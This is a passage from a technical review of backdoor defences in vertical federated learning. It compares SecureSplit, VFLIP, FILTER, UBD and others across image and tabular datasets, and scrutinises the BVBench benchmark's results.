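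Compared with the last column, SecureSplit's result looks worse on MNIST than on CINIC-10. Its 2% on MNIST is its lowest figure, but a model that gets 96% of digits right should mistake only about 0.4% of them for the target class. Ordinary errors could explain all of its 4% on CINIC-10. FILTER's 10.4% on MNIST is harder to interpret because it depends on whether Hu and colleagues counted digits that truly belong to the target class. If they did, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 10%. If they didn't, the backdoor still worked on roughly one triggered digit in ten.

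Results for other attacks are similar. With SecureSplit, the average success rate over five attacks was 3% on MNIST and 6% on each of the other three datasets. VFLIP did worst against the fixed-mark version of BadVFL when the attacker had to infer labels. That attack still succeeded about 14% of the time on all three of VFLIP's image datasets. Without a defence, it had succeeded 31% of the time on CIFAR-10, 21% on CINIC-10 and 61% on Imagenette, so VFLIP reduced the success rate much more on Imagenette than on CINIC-10. Cho and colleagues also tested VFLIP against three cooperating attackers among eight participants, and the average success rates were 6.9% on CIFAR-10, 3.8% on CINIC-10 and 3.0% on Imagenette.

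The best-matched comparison comes from FILTER. Hu and colleagues tested four attacks with two, four and eight participants and two kinds of bottom model, running all 24 combinations on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The set-ups were much the same, except that some attacks started earlier on CINIC-10 and one added noise to its trigger only on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate under FILTER was 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on CINIC-10, and FILTER lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on both. A drop of ten points or more in clean accuracy therefore doesn't in itself seem to be a problem for FILTER.

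Shui and colleagues tested ProtoGuard-SL more narrowly, comparing its results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. SVHN also has ten classes and 32 × 32 colour images. Attack success was 3 to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 7% on SVHN, and accuracy under the defence was 83 to 87% on both. The two datasets were about equally hard for the networks in this test, so the results are little evidence of how the defence performs on harder datasets.

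### Why FILTER scored lowest on the easiest dataset

Hu and colleagues summarise each result with a score that combines accuracy and attack success:

score = ½ (A/A₀ − S/S₀ + 1),

where A and S are the clean accuracy and attack success rate with the defence, and A₀ and S₀ are the same rates without it. (If S₀ is below chance, they use chance instead.) Having no defence scores 0.5. A defence that stops the attack at no cost in accuracy scores 1.

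FILTER's lowest score was 0.69, on MNIST, against the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues. It scored 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CINIC-10 against the same attack. Hu and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the score is at least 0.8 on every dataset, but the MNIST score contradicts this.

Their explanation is that FILTER's search for low losses is unreliable when an attack succeeds less often than the model classifies clean images correctly. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 46% of the time without a defence, while clean accuracy was 99%. Nearly every clean digit must have had a very low loss, so examples with a partly learned trigger wouldn't stand out. This part of FILTER can therefore have more trouble with an easy dataset than with a harder one. The other three attacks succeeded 66 to 100% of the time on MNIST, and FILTER scored at least 0.95 against them.

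The score also exaggerates the difference between datasets, because it divides by the undefended success rate. FILTER reduced BadVFL's success rate from 46% to 27% on MNIST and from 94% to 32% on CINIC-10. The reduction was larger on CINIC-10, but the remaining success rate was also higher. The CINIC-10 score is also uncertain because some of the published figures for BadVFL and VILLAIN on that dataset are identical to two decimal places. These are the accuracy and attack success without a defence, and the accuracy with FILTER. One set of figures may be an accidental copy of the other.

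### Where harder images did cause trouble

The clearest failure on a harder dataset is UBD's search for poisoned training examples. UBD splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. Chen, Xiang and colleagues measured how well this separated poisoned from clean examples, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is no better than guessing). The table shows this area, along with accuracy and attack success, in per cent, before and after UBD retrains the top model. LRB is the attack that swaps embeddings between examples.

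| Dataset | Attack | Area under the curve | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 1.00 | 82.5 → 82.5 | 99.8 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRB | 0.90 | 73.5 → 76.5 | 94.1 → 1.7 |
| CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 0.54 | 75.2 → 71.7 | 99.9 → 5.7 |
| CINIC-10 | LRB | 0.60 | 61.1 → 65.6 | 88.2 → 10.8 |
| Imagenette | VILLAIN | 1.00 | 73.2 → 72.2 | 100 → 0 |
| Imagenette | LRB | 0.95 | 59.7 → 61.4 | 93.9 → 0 |

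Clean accuracy doesn't explain the failure on CINIC-10, because under VILLAIN the undefended model was slightly less accurate on Imagenette, where the search worked perfectly. The two datasets have the same number of classes, and CINIC-10's images are smaller.

Variation within each class is a more plausible explanation. CINIC-10 combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so k-means might split a class by source instead of separating clean images from poisoned ones. Source can't be the whole explanation, because about 22% of CINIC-10 comes from CIFAR-10, while the smaller cluster under VILLAIN included 44% of the clean examples. Other differences, such as light and dark backgrounds, may have mattered more.

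Before clustering, UBD drops examples that the model misclassifies, which helps a little. For VILLAIN on CINIC-10, this step raised the area from 0.45 to 0.54, from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. For LRB, it made little difference on CINIC-10 and slightly lowered the area on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Chen, Xiang and colleagues suggest that low model accuracy under LRB limits the step's usefulness.

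An older defence, training with clipped and noisy gradients, also did worse on the harder datasets. In the same group's tests, VILLAIN succeeded 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 under this defence and nearly 100% on both CINIC-10 and Imagenette. But the CIFAR-10 figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 39 points. Four runs near 3% and one at 100% would give this average and spread, so the defence may have failed completely in one CIFAR-10 run too.

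Cho and colleagues found a similar decline when the VILLAIN attacker knew the labels. Under noisy gradients, the attack's success rate was 64% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CINIC-10 and 89% on Imagenette. When the attacker had to infer the labels, the rates were 20%, 12% and 24% respectively, so the lowest was on CINIC-10 rather than CIFAR-10.

### Does the defence cost more accuracy?

VFLIP replaces every embedding with a reconstruction, so it always loses some information. Cho and colleagues report that accuracy falls by an average of 2.21% on CIFAR-10, 2.38% on CINIC-10 and 3.37% on Imagenette. Their tables show that these figures are relative to the original accuracy. In percentage points, the losses are 1.7, 1.5 and 2.5. Imagenette has the largest loss by both measures, but the loss on CINIC-10 is slightly larger than on CIFAR-10 in relative terms and slightly smaller in percentage points.

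With three attackers among eight participants, the losses were 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CINIC-10 and 3.9 on Imagenette. Imagenette therefore adds little loss compared with going from four participants to eight.

A much bigger difference appears in Dou and colleagues' results for the trimmed mean, the rule that drops extreme values in each coordinate. Under VILLAIN, it reduced accuracy by 1 point on CIFAR-10, 6 on MNIST, 10 on CINIC-10 and 17 on Imagenette. This looks like a rule that breaks down as images get harder. The other attacks do not show the same pattern:

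| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Fu | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| BadVFL | 6 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| He | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Adaptive | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

Each entry is the loss of accuracy in points, so the negative entry is a gain. The adaptive attack searches for the largest trigger that SecureSplit accepts. On average, the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by only two points more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10. It discards extreme values regardless of who sent them, and at a poison rate of 1% nearly all of those values must come from honest participants. The accuracy lost on one dataset therefore shouldn't depend much on the attack, so the jump from −2 to 17 on Imagenette probably reflects variation between training runs. Dou and colleagues report a single figure for each case, with no measure of spread.

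The same doubt applies to SecureSplit's own accuracy, which was higher than the undefended model's on all four datasets. The average gain was 2 to 3 points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 and about 4 on Imagenette. A filter that discards training data shouldn't normally improve accuracy, and it seems least likely to on Imagenette, which has the least data.

Another weakness of comparing datasets in this study is that the bottom models also differed. Dou and colleagues used a fully connected network for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG-19, a much deeper convolutional network, for CINIC-10 and Imagenette. The difference between their CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 results is therefore partly due to the change of network. Cho and colleagues used VGG-19 for all three image datasets, which makes their results easier to compare across datasets.

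### One training task failed on Imagenette

VFLIP's autoencoder learns two tasks, predicting one participant's embedding from all the others (all but one) and predicting it from a single other (one to one). Cho and colleagues also trained it on each task alone. The table shows the range of clean accuracy over two attacks, with and without knowledge of the labels.

| Training tasks | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Imagenette |
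|---|---|---|---|
| All but one | 66–73% | 60–63% | 25–41% |
| One to one | 73–76% | 61–63% | 71–73% |
| Both | 74–76% | 61–63% | 70–73% |

On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, either task alone was enough for a usable model. On Imagenette, using only the all-but-one task made the model unusable. This is surprising because that task gives the autoencoder more information, with three embeddings as input instead of one.

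Cho and colleagues do not explain the result, but their settings suggest that the autoencoder was undertrained. They trained it for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 50 epochs on Imagenette's 9,469, which comes to about 1,000,000 and 470,000 examples. If the batch size was the same, the autoencoder had fewer than half as many updates on Imagenette. Those updates were also much smaller in the all-but-one task, which used a learning rate of 0.01 rather than the 0.1 used in the other task. On CINIC-10, the autoencoder had more updates than on CIFAR-10 and worked well despite the lower clean accuracy. If this explanation is right, the cause was the small dataset, not the larger photographs, and longer training would fix the problem.

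Attack success rate is not enough by itself to judge a defence. In the same experiment, with the all-but-one task alone, VILLAIN had a success rate of 0% on Imagenette when the attacker knew the labels, but clean accuracy was 29%, too low for the model to be useful.

### What tuning can hide

Cho and colleagues made two changes to VFLIP. They trained it for 50 epochs on Imagenette, and they raised the threshold for a suspicious score from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, the higher threshold would cut the share of clean scores above it from 2.3% to 0.6%.

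They also changed the attacks for Imagenette. VILLAIN's trigger had a size of 4, compared with 3 on the other datasets, and the attackers multiplied their learning rate by 1.2 instead of 2. BadVFL's mark was 40 × 40 pixels instead of 5 × 5, and covered about 13% of the attacker's quarter of the image instead of 10%.

Some of these changes are reasonable, since a five-pixel mark on a large photograph would be a much weaker attack and a small dataset needs more epochs. A server can also choose settings that keep accuracy high if it has clean examples to measure accuracy on. But it can't choose the threshold that gives the lowest attack success rate, because it doesn't know the trigger. Cho and colleagues report accuracy and attack success rate for a range of thresholds and conclude that 2 and 2.5 work well, but they don't say how they would have chosen these values without the attack results.

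The higher threshold should preserve accuracy on Imagenette by causing fewer false alarms. It should also let more triggers through, but the larger VILLAIN trigger is easier to detect. The low attack success against VFLIP on Imagenette therefore doesn't show how well the CIFAR-10 version of the defence would work on harder images. That version might have done nearly as well, since with four participants VFLIP needs three votes to remove an embedding, and a slightly lower threshold would rarely produce three false votes. The number of epochs probably matters more than the threshold.

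The older defences had an even greater advantage in this comparison. For pruning and for noise on the embeddings, Cho and colleagues tried many settings and reported the one with the lowest attack success that kept accuracy acceptable. A real server couldn't choose settings this way, so the older defences would probably do worse in practice than in these tables.

Other groups' results for VFLIP suggest that the set-up matters more than the dataset. The following results are all for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with four participants.

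| Tested by | Bottom model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | VGG-19 | 77 → 75 | 87 → 3 |
| Dou and colleagues | fully connected | 84 → 76 | 76 → 17 |
| Shui and colleagues | fully connected | 80 → 65 | 92 → 35 |
| Shui and colleagues | VGG-19 | 83 → 68 | 87 → 27 |
| Shui and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 86 → 74 | 90 → 37 |

On this one dataset, the attack success rate under VFLIP ranges from 3% to 37%. In Cho and colleagues' own tests of the same attack, the rate differed by less than one percentage point between CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Imagenette. The bottom model doesn't explain the range, because the rate with VGG-19 was 3% in one study and 27% in another. The groups also used different poison rates, trigger sizes and training lengths. Dou and colleagues and Shui and colleagues tested VFLIP as a competitor to their own methods.

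In Dou and colleagues' tests, five attacks against VFLIP had an average success rate of 11% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR-10, 20% on CINIC-10 and 14% on Imagenette. CINIC-10 was again the hardest dataset, as it was for UBD's clustering. Zhao and colleagues found that small changes, such as the depth of the top model or the choice of optimiser, can significantly affect both attacks and defences. A difference of a few points between datasets in a single study is therefore weak evidence that one is harder than another.

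### What would happen with more classes?

FILTER and ProtoGuard-SL compare embeddings that have the same label. The number of such embeddings in a batch is inversely proportional to the number of classes. The table assumes classes of equal size, and its last two columns also assume that the attacker poisons 30% of the target class, roughly the rate in FILTER's ten-class tests.

| Classes | Per class in a batch of 256 | Per class in a batch of 5,000 | Poisoned in a batch of 256 | Poisoned examples with another in the same batch |
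|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 500 | 7.7 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 50 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.08 | 7% |

FILTER uses batches of 256. Its first part looks for nearly identical embeddings from one participant that have the same label, so it needs at least two copies of a trigger vector in the same batch. With ten classes, a copy almost always shares its batch with another. With 100 classes, nearly half of the copies would be the only one in their batch, and this part would miss them. With 1,000 classes, it would miss more than nine in ten. This part is the one that stops the He attack. FILTER's other part ranks the whole batch by loss and doesn't compare examples within a class, so it should depend less on the number of classes.

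Shui and colleagues used batches of 5,000 for ProtoGuard-SL. With 1,000 classes, the server would have to compute each class's typical embedding from about five examples. If a coordinate is normally distributed, the median of five values is typically off by about half a standard deviation, compared with about a twentieth for the median of 500. In a batch of 256, most of the classes present would have only one example. At the default threshold, ProtoGuard-SL's ranking rule removes nothing from a class with one or two examples, so the filter would remove almost nothing from such a batch.

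SecureSplit ignores labels, but it may have a related problem. It uses UMAP to reduce embeddings to two dimensions, and UMAP usually links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours. With five examples per class, most of those neighbours would have to come from other classes, so the map might no longer separate the classes.

The standard poison rates also become too high as the number of classes grows, because an attacker who can't change labels can only use images from the target class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes. A poison rate of 1% would be 500 images, which is the entire target class. With 1,000 equal classes, it would be ten times the size of the target class. Researchers would need to set the rate as a share of the target class instead. If an attacker poisoned a tenth of that class, a batch of 5,000 would contain on average 50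 poisoned examples with ten classes, 5 with 100 and 0.5 with 1,000.

A server could use larger batches, but it would need 25,600 examples per batch to have about 26 from each of 1,000 classes. It could instead fill each batch from only a few classes, since it chooses the examples and knows their labels. Ten classes per batch would restore the numbers in the first row of the table. But participants see which examples are in each batch, so a dishonest one could learn which customers tend to appear together. That would help it guess labels, the main information it lacks.

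Batch size matters less for VFLIP and UBD because they use all the saved training embeddings after training ends. On the full ImageNet, they would have about 1,300 examples per class, more than on Imagenette. On CIFAR-100, they would have only 500. UBD's clean validation set, at 5% of the training data, would shrink from 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 to 25 on CIFAR-100, so its estimate of each class's clean average would be about three times as noisy. UBD also constructs a candidate trigger for every class and picks the one that changes the most predictions. With 100 candidates instead of ten, it is more likely to pick a class that isn't the attacker's target.

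More classes could help a server that compares participants' lists of likely classes, as VFLMonitor does, because it would miss fewer triggers through accidental overlaps. Two unrelated lists of four classes share no class 85% of the time when the dataset has 100 classes, but 7% of the time when it has ten. But honest participants would also have more ways to disagree, so false alarms could increase.

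### Evidence from more than ten classes

The image datasets used to test SecureSplit, VFLIP, FILTER, UBD and ProtoGuard-SL have at most ten classes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the existing attacks and defences, including VFLMonitor and Yuan and colleagues' detector, all use CIFAR-10. There seem to be no results for any of these defences on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, or on the full ImageNet.

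He and Chang's attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with over 99% on their four other datasets. A defence tested on CIFAR-100 might therefore face a weaker attack, and a low attack success rate there would have to be judged against that lower baseline.

In centrally trained networks, two detectors that were nearly perfect on small images did poorly on photographs from twenty ImageNet classes, so the ten-class results may not carry over to harder datasets. CIFAR-100 would be an easy first test. It has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, so researchers could keep the bottom models and batch size fixed, poison the same share of the target class, and measure how much the larger number of classes affects detection.

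## Do the defences work on data that organisations really hold separately?

Most of the results so far come from photographs that researchers split among simulated participants. Data held by real organisations, such as a bank and an insurer, isn't divided this way. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, to test attacks and defences on data with more natural divisions, and the defences did much worse there than in their designers' own tests. VFLIP did so badly that the data may not be the only cause.

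### Why half a photograph is a poor substitute

The left and right halves of a CIFAR-10 image are the same kind of data and about equally useful for recognising the class. Their colours are almost the same where they meet, and both usually show part of the same object. A bank's account balances and an insurer's claims are different kinds of data and only loosely related, and one may predict repayment much better than the other.

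The artificial division probably favours VFLIP, which relies on predicting one participant's embedding from another's.

Wu, Hou and He, in *VertiBench*, measured how much artificial and natural divisions differ. Their score is

I = average over all pairs i ≠ j of [P(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − P(Xᵢ, Xᵢ)],

where Xᵢ is participant *i*'s table of features and P is a measure of correlation between two tables, from 0 to 1. Suppose ten columns all rise and fall with a customer's income, ten others with the customer's health, and income and health are unrelated. The score is lowest when the bank has all the income columns and the insurer all the health columns. It reaches its maximum of 0 when each company has five of both.

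In most public datasets with a natural division, the participants' data are weakly correlated, while the equal splits that researchers make produce strong correlation. Wu and colleagues shuffled the columns of Vehicle, a set of sensor readings, and used an algorithm to split them again with as little correlation as possible. The algorithm reproduced the real division exactly. They also reviewed eleven methods of vertical training, none of which had been tested on naturally divided data in its original paper. According to *MARS-VFL*, another benchmark, privacy concerns are the reason few such datasets are public.

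Zhao and colleagues took three datasets from *VertiBench* and two, KUHAR and PTB-XL, from *MARS-VFL*. The last column gives the attack success rate of a model that ignores the trigger, averaged over all possible target classes. Under BVBench's definition, this is one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Participants | Classes | Examples | Success if the trigger does nothing |
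|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | images of places, by land type | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 25% |
| KUHAR | motion-sensor readings, by activity | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | heart recordings and tabular data, by diagnosis | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 20% |
| Vehicle | sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 33.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | numerical features of web photographs | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 50% |

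These divisions follow real boundaries between sensors or types of measurement, but not between companies. In NUS-WIDE, the five participants hold different measurements of each photograph, such as colour and texture. For Satellite, Wu and colleagues took 16 satellite images of each place and assumed that a different organisation had taken each one. The images differ in weather and light but show the same ground, so using them together may be more like joining parts of one photograph than combining the records of a bank and an insurer.

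The classes also vary in size, unlike those of CIFAR-10. In Satellite, 61.3% of places belong to the largest land-cover class and 4.8% to the smallest.

### Nine attacks under one set-up

Zhao and colleagues trained every model for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser, the same learning rate and no image augmentation. The bottom models were ResNet-18 for images, a small fully connected network for tables and a recurrent network for heart recordings. The top model always had two layers. For each attack and defence, Zhao and colleagues mostly used the settings from its original paper. If those settings varied by dataset, they used the CIFAR-10 ones everywhere, and they chose any missing settings through a small search on CIFAR-10.

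They also gave the attackers the knowledge that the original papers assumed, such as a few labelled examples, although they think a real participant would have none of it.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the target classes. BackSplitVFL is the He attack, HijackVFL comes from Qiu and colleagues, and BadVFL* is the fixed-mark attack by Xuan and colleagues. LMP, PMP, LFBA and BAEVFL are more recent attacks.

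| Attack | Trigger added to | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | embedding | 88 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 88 | 82 |
| LMP | embedding | 92 | 69 | 36 | 58 | 96 | 100 |
| PMP | embedding | 50 | 30 | 42 | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| HijackVFL | embedding | 64 | 39 | 8 | 29 | 90 | 96 |
| VILLAIN | embedding | 10 | 15 | 0 | 26 | 41 | 55 |
| BadVFL* | input | 57 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 93 | 99 |
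| LFBA | input | 26 | 21 | 8 | 78 | 95 | 98 |
| BAEVFL | input | 68 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 33 | 70 |
| BadVFL | input | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 37 | 50 |
| *Trigger does nothing* | | 10 | 25 | 6 | 20 | 33 | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, the VILLAIN, LFBA and BadVFL attacks each succeeded less than 30% of the time, although Naseri and colleagues had reported 85% for BadVFL. BadVFL* succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 95% that Xuan and colleagues had reported. Results also varied greatly between datasets. BadVFL* succeeded 99% of the time on NUS-WIDE but only 7% on KUHAR, where six of the nine attacks had almost no effect.

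Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is strong on every dataset. BackSplitVFL comes close, with at least 72% on all six, but its large embeddings are easy to spot.

VILLAIN's failure needs more explanation, because several other groups got the attack to work on CIFAR-10. Chen, Xiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.82% with the same number of participants and the same bottom model as BVBench. They adjusted the attack's settings to make it as strong as possible, with a poison rate of 5%. Cho, Dou, Hu and Shui, each working with colleagues, measured success rates of at least 76%.

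In BVBench, VILLAIN also damaged the model it was supposed to leave intact, with clean accuracy on KUHAR falling from 63% to 12%. This is possibly because VILLAIN raises the attacker's learning rate before poisoning starts. Its designers used stochastic gradient descent, and the same increase may have a different effect with Adam. The implementation could also contain an error. Either way, the 10% is weak evidence that VILLAIN is harmless, though it suggests that the attack needs careful tuning, which is difficult for an attacker who doesn't see the model's predictions during training.

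Some attacks were unstable even within one training run. BAEVFL's success rate on Vehicle fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later, so its result depends on when training stops. The published average for Vehicle is 33.33%, the same average that would result if the attack succeeded completely for one of three target classes and failed for the other two.

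### The largest class is the easiest target

On Satellite, almost every attack worked best when the target was land cover, the largest class. The trigger may not account for all of this difference. For each true class, BVBench measures the share of triggered examples that the model assigns to the target, and the attack success rate is the average of these shares. Suppose a model with no backdoor recognises 90% of land-cover images and mistakes 30% of the images in each of the other three classes for land cover. Its attack success rate for that target would be (90 + 30 + 30 + 30)/4 = 45%.

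The imbalance grew when the attacker planted a separate trigger for every class. BackSplitVFL then succeeded 100% of the time for land cover and never for the other three classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the triggers compete, training favours the one for the largest class.

Knowing the labels better did not always help the attacker. LFBA failed on Satellite even when Zhao and colleagues gave it every true label. LFBA's own method of guessing labels worked well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL.

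### Results for the defences

BVBench measures clean and recovered accuracy with the macro-F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the model classifies correctly with the share of the model's predictions for that class that are correct.

Each cell in the table lists clean accuracy, attack success and recovered accuracy, in that order, as percentages averaged over the nine attacks and all target classes.

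| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64, 37, 48 | 63, 20, 27 | 42, 49, 28 | 84, 74, 36 | 78, 83, 49 |
| VFLIP | 19, 31, 18 | 0.3, 6, 0.3 | 5, 24, 7 | 22, 34, 21 | 42, 50, 42 |
| VFLMonitor | 56, 31, 50 | 26, 7, 16 | 25, 25, 19 | 63, 29, 32 | 77, 60, 73 |
| UBD | 66, 36, 42 | 51, 22, 28 | 40, 50, 24 | 83, 72, 32 | 77, 72, 59 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 61, 21, 43 | 60, 15, 26 | 41, 30, 26 | 81, 38, 32 | 74, 72, 48 |
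| Embedding normalisation | 55, 33, 45 | 58, 14, 37 | 43, 48, 30 | 85, 74, 43 | 77, 54, 68 |

The detector by Yuan and colleagues, which BVBench calls GBD, offered the best compromise between the first two measures. It lowered clean accuracy by only one to four points. It cut attack success on Vehicle from 74% to 38%, close to the 33% for a model that ignores the trigger, but reduced it much less on NUS-WIDE.

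VFLMonitor came within about ten points of that level on every dataset, but clean accuracy fell by more than half on KUHAR and by 21 points on Vehicle. UBD mostly preserved clean accuracy but had almost no effect on the attacks, except on NUS-WIDE.

These averages include attacks that rarely succeeded even with no defence. On KUHAR, six attacks had undefended success rates of 8% or less, so the overall average of 20% came mostly from BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP. Halving the success rates of these three would lower the average by only about eight points.

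Recovered accuracy is best compared with the first row, because an undefended model also classifies some triggered examples correctly. VFLIP and the detector by Yuan and colleagues were both below that row on all five datasets, which means that the final predictions for triggered examples were on average worse with either defence than with none. This comparison undervalues the detector, which is meant to raise an alarm. A server might respond by investigating the query, and recovered accuracy doesn't include the benefit of doing so.

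Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence raises recovered accuracy to the level of clean accuracy. VFLMonitor nearly did so on NUS-WIDE, with recovered accuracy of 73% against clean accuracy of 77%, but recovery should be easiest on that dataset because it has only two classes.

General defences had the highest recovered accuracy on three of the five datasets, although Zhao and colleagues write that specialised defences have a clear advantage over them. Normalising every embedding to the same length raised recovered accuracy on four of the five. The best result on Vehicle, 54%, came from adding noise to the gradients that the server returns, and the best on PTB-XL, 35%, came from randomly blanking out parts of the embeddings.

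Detection was also unreliable. VFLMonitor could not achieve both a high detection rate and a low false positive rate. VFLIP detected triggers well on the Vehicle dataset but poorly on PTB-XL.

The defences also protected some target classes better than others. VFLIP, gradient noise and embedding normalisation lowered attack success for some targets on the Satellite dataset but raised it for land cover. When the attacker had a trigger for every class, the defences again protected the largest class least.

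### Did VFLIP give the same answer to everything?

VFLIP's clean accuracy was below one divided by the number of classes on all five datasets. A model that gives every example the same answer would score in this range. If the chosen class makes up a share p of the examples, its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p) and every other class scores 0, so with C classes the macro-F1 is

(1/C) · 2p/(1 + p).

On Satellite, always answering "land cover" gives ¼ × 2 × 0.613/1.613, or 19.0%. VFLIP scored 18.73%.

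The NUS-WIDE results are a stronger sign that the model always predicts the same class. VFLIP's clean and recovered accuracy were both exactly 41.94%, so adding triggers did not change the score, and its attack success rate was exactly 50%. If a two-class model always predicts the same class, attacks targeting that class always appear to succeed and attacks targeting the other class never do, which averages to 50%. An accuracy of 41.94% would follow if the predicted class made up about 72% of the examples.

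The other attack success rates also suggest that the model gives the same answer for every input. Such a model has a success rate of either 0 or 100% in each run, so the average must equal the number of successful runs divided by the total. The table is based on the assumption that there was one run for each attack and target class.

| Dataset | Runs | VFLIP's attack success | Nearest whole number of successful runs |
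|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 36 | 30.56% | 11 (30.56%) |
| KUHAR | 162 | 6.18% | 10 (6.17%) |
| PTB-XL | 45 | 24.44% | 11 (24.44%) |
| Vehicle | 27 | 33.62% | 9 (33.33%) |
| NUS-WIDE | 18 | 50.00% | 9 (50.00%) |

The figures for three of the five datasets match to two decimal places. For each of those three, a figure picked at random would match less than once in 200 tries. The figures for KUHAR and Vehicle are slightly off, so a few of those models must have varied their answers.

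This is an inference from the published averages, not something Zhao and colleagues report. It doesn't quite fit their statement that VFLIP reduced attack success on Satellite to below 10% for each of the three smaller classes, because one complete success among the nine attacks per class would already give 11%. Perhaps some of those models also gave more than one answer, or their wording is imprecise. Gradient noise may have had the same problem on PTB-XL, where the attack success rate against it was also 24.44%.

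VFLIP's voting rule may have contributed to its poor results, but it doesn't explain all of them. As published, the rule can never flag an embedding when there are only two participants, as in KUHAR and Vehicle, but VFLIP also did badly on NUS-WIDE, which has five participants, and Satellite, which has sixteen. A vote that flags nothing also wouldn't by itself make a model give the same answer every time, and BVBench's version evidently did flag triggers on Vehicle.

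The reconstruction step is a more likely cause of the collapse, because it changes every embedding, flagged or not. If the participants' data are unrelated, the autoencoder's best prediction for each embedding is close to an average. The top model would then receive nearly the same input for every customer, and might well produce the same output for all of them. In that case, the collapse would be a real consequence of naturally divided data.

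But the participants' embeddings are probably more closely related than that. Training makes them useful for predicting the same label, so one participant's embedding should at least help predict the class of another's. The sixteen images in Satellite also show the same place.

The settings could be the cause instead. Cho and colleagues trained the autoencoder with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, which are 100 and 10 times the rate BVBench uses for the joint model. If BVBench used those rates with Adam, training could easily have failed. Scaling could also be the cause. VFLIP standardises the embeddings before passing them to the autoencoder, but the published algorithm has no explicit step that restores the original scale before the top model uses them. Without that step, the top model would receive inputs unlike any it had trained on. BVBench's appendix doesn't settle the matter, so checking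 would require tracing the embeddings through the code.

VFLIP's attack success rates in BVBench don't show that it blocked backdoors. On KUHAR, its attack success rate was 6.18%, the lowest of all eight defences, but its clean accuracy was 0.31%.

### Different set-ups or failed defences?

BVBench arguably did not test these defences as their designers had built them. Cho and colleagues used four or eight participants, a different optimiser from BVBench's and a few settings chosen for each dataset. They also tested VFLIP on data other than photographs: a bank's marketing records and a version of NUS-WIDE with image and text features. With one attacker among four participants, accuracy stayed at 90 to 92% on the bank data and 80 to 81% on NUS-WIDE, and the attacks succeeded 6 to 13% of the time. VFLIP can work on tabular data, although the researchers themselves divided the features among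 the participants in those tests.

The two NUS-WIDE results are not directly comparable because Cho and colleagues used five classes and included text, while BVBench uses two classes and only image features.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues, who designed UBD, report a similar gap. On NUS-WIDE with image and text features and two participants, UBD reduced VILLAIN's success from nearly 100% to 2%. BVBench averages results over nine attacks, including several that replace the whole embedding. UBD is less suited to those because it estimates an added trigger. It also relies on statistics stored in the top model's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training, and Chen, Xiang and colleagues found that it removed backdoors much less well without them. BVBench describes its top models only as two-layer networks. If these have no batch-normalisation layers, UBD had no such statistics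 to use.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the settings because in practice a server can't tune them for each dataset. But a server can at least check clean accuracy on labelled examples it has kept out of training. A bank whose model got almost every customer wrong would notice, and would either change the settings or switch the defence off. For such a bank, VFLIP's result on KUHAR would mean that the defence is hard to set up rather than that it gives a false sense of security.

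*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, independently supports the broader complaint about inconsistent testing. It also reports large differences between published set-ups, and errors in the official code of several attacks that made the attacks look stronger than they were. Benchmarks can have code errors too. BVBench contains more than 20,000 lines of code, and its designers had to rewrite many of the methods from scratch. They say they contacted the original authors when their results didn't match.

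BVBench seems to have no published replies or replications yet. The most useful check would be to test its version of VFLIP on CIFAR-10. This would take fairly little work, since Zhao and colleagues already used that dataset to validate their versions of the methods, though their main table of defence results leaves it out. If their VFLIP kept about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four participants, as Cho and colleagues' did, its collapse on the other datasets would be much stronger evidence against the method. If it collapsed on CIFAR-10 too, the implementation or its settings would be the more likely cause.

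Tests on data from real companies will be harder to arrange. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that organisations still make little use of vertical learning, and that some common practical situations have few or no suitable training methods, even without a defence.

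## When do the defences fail?

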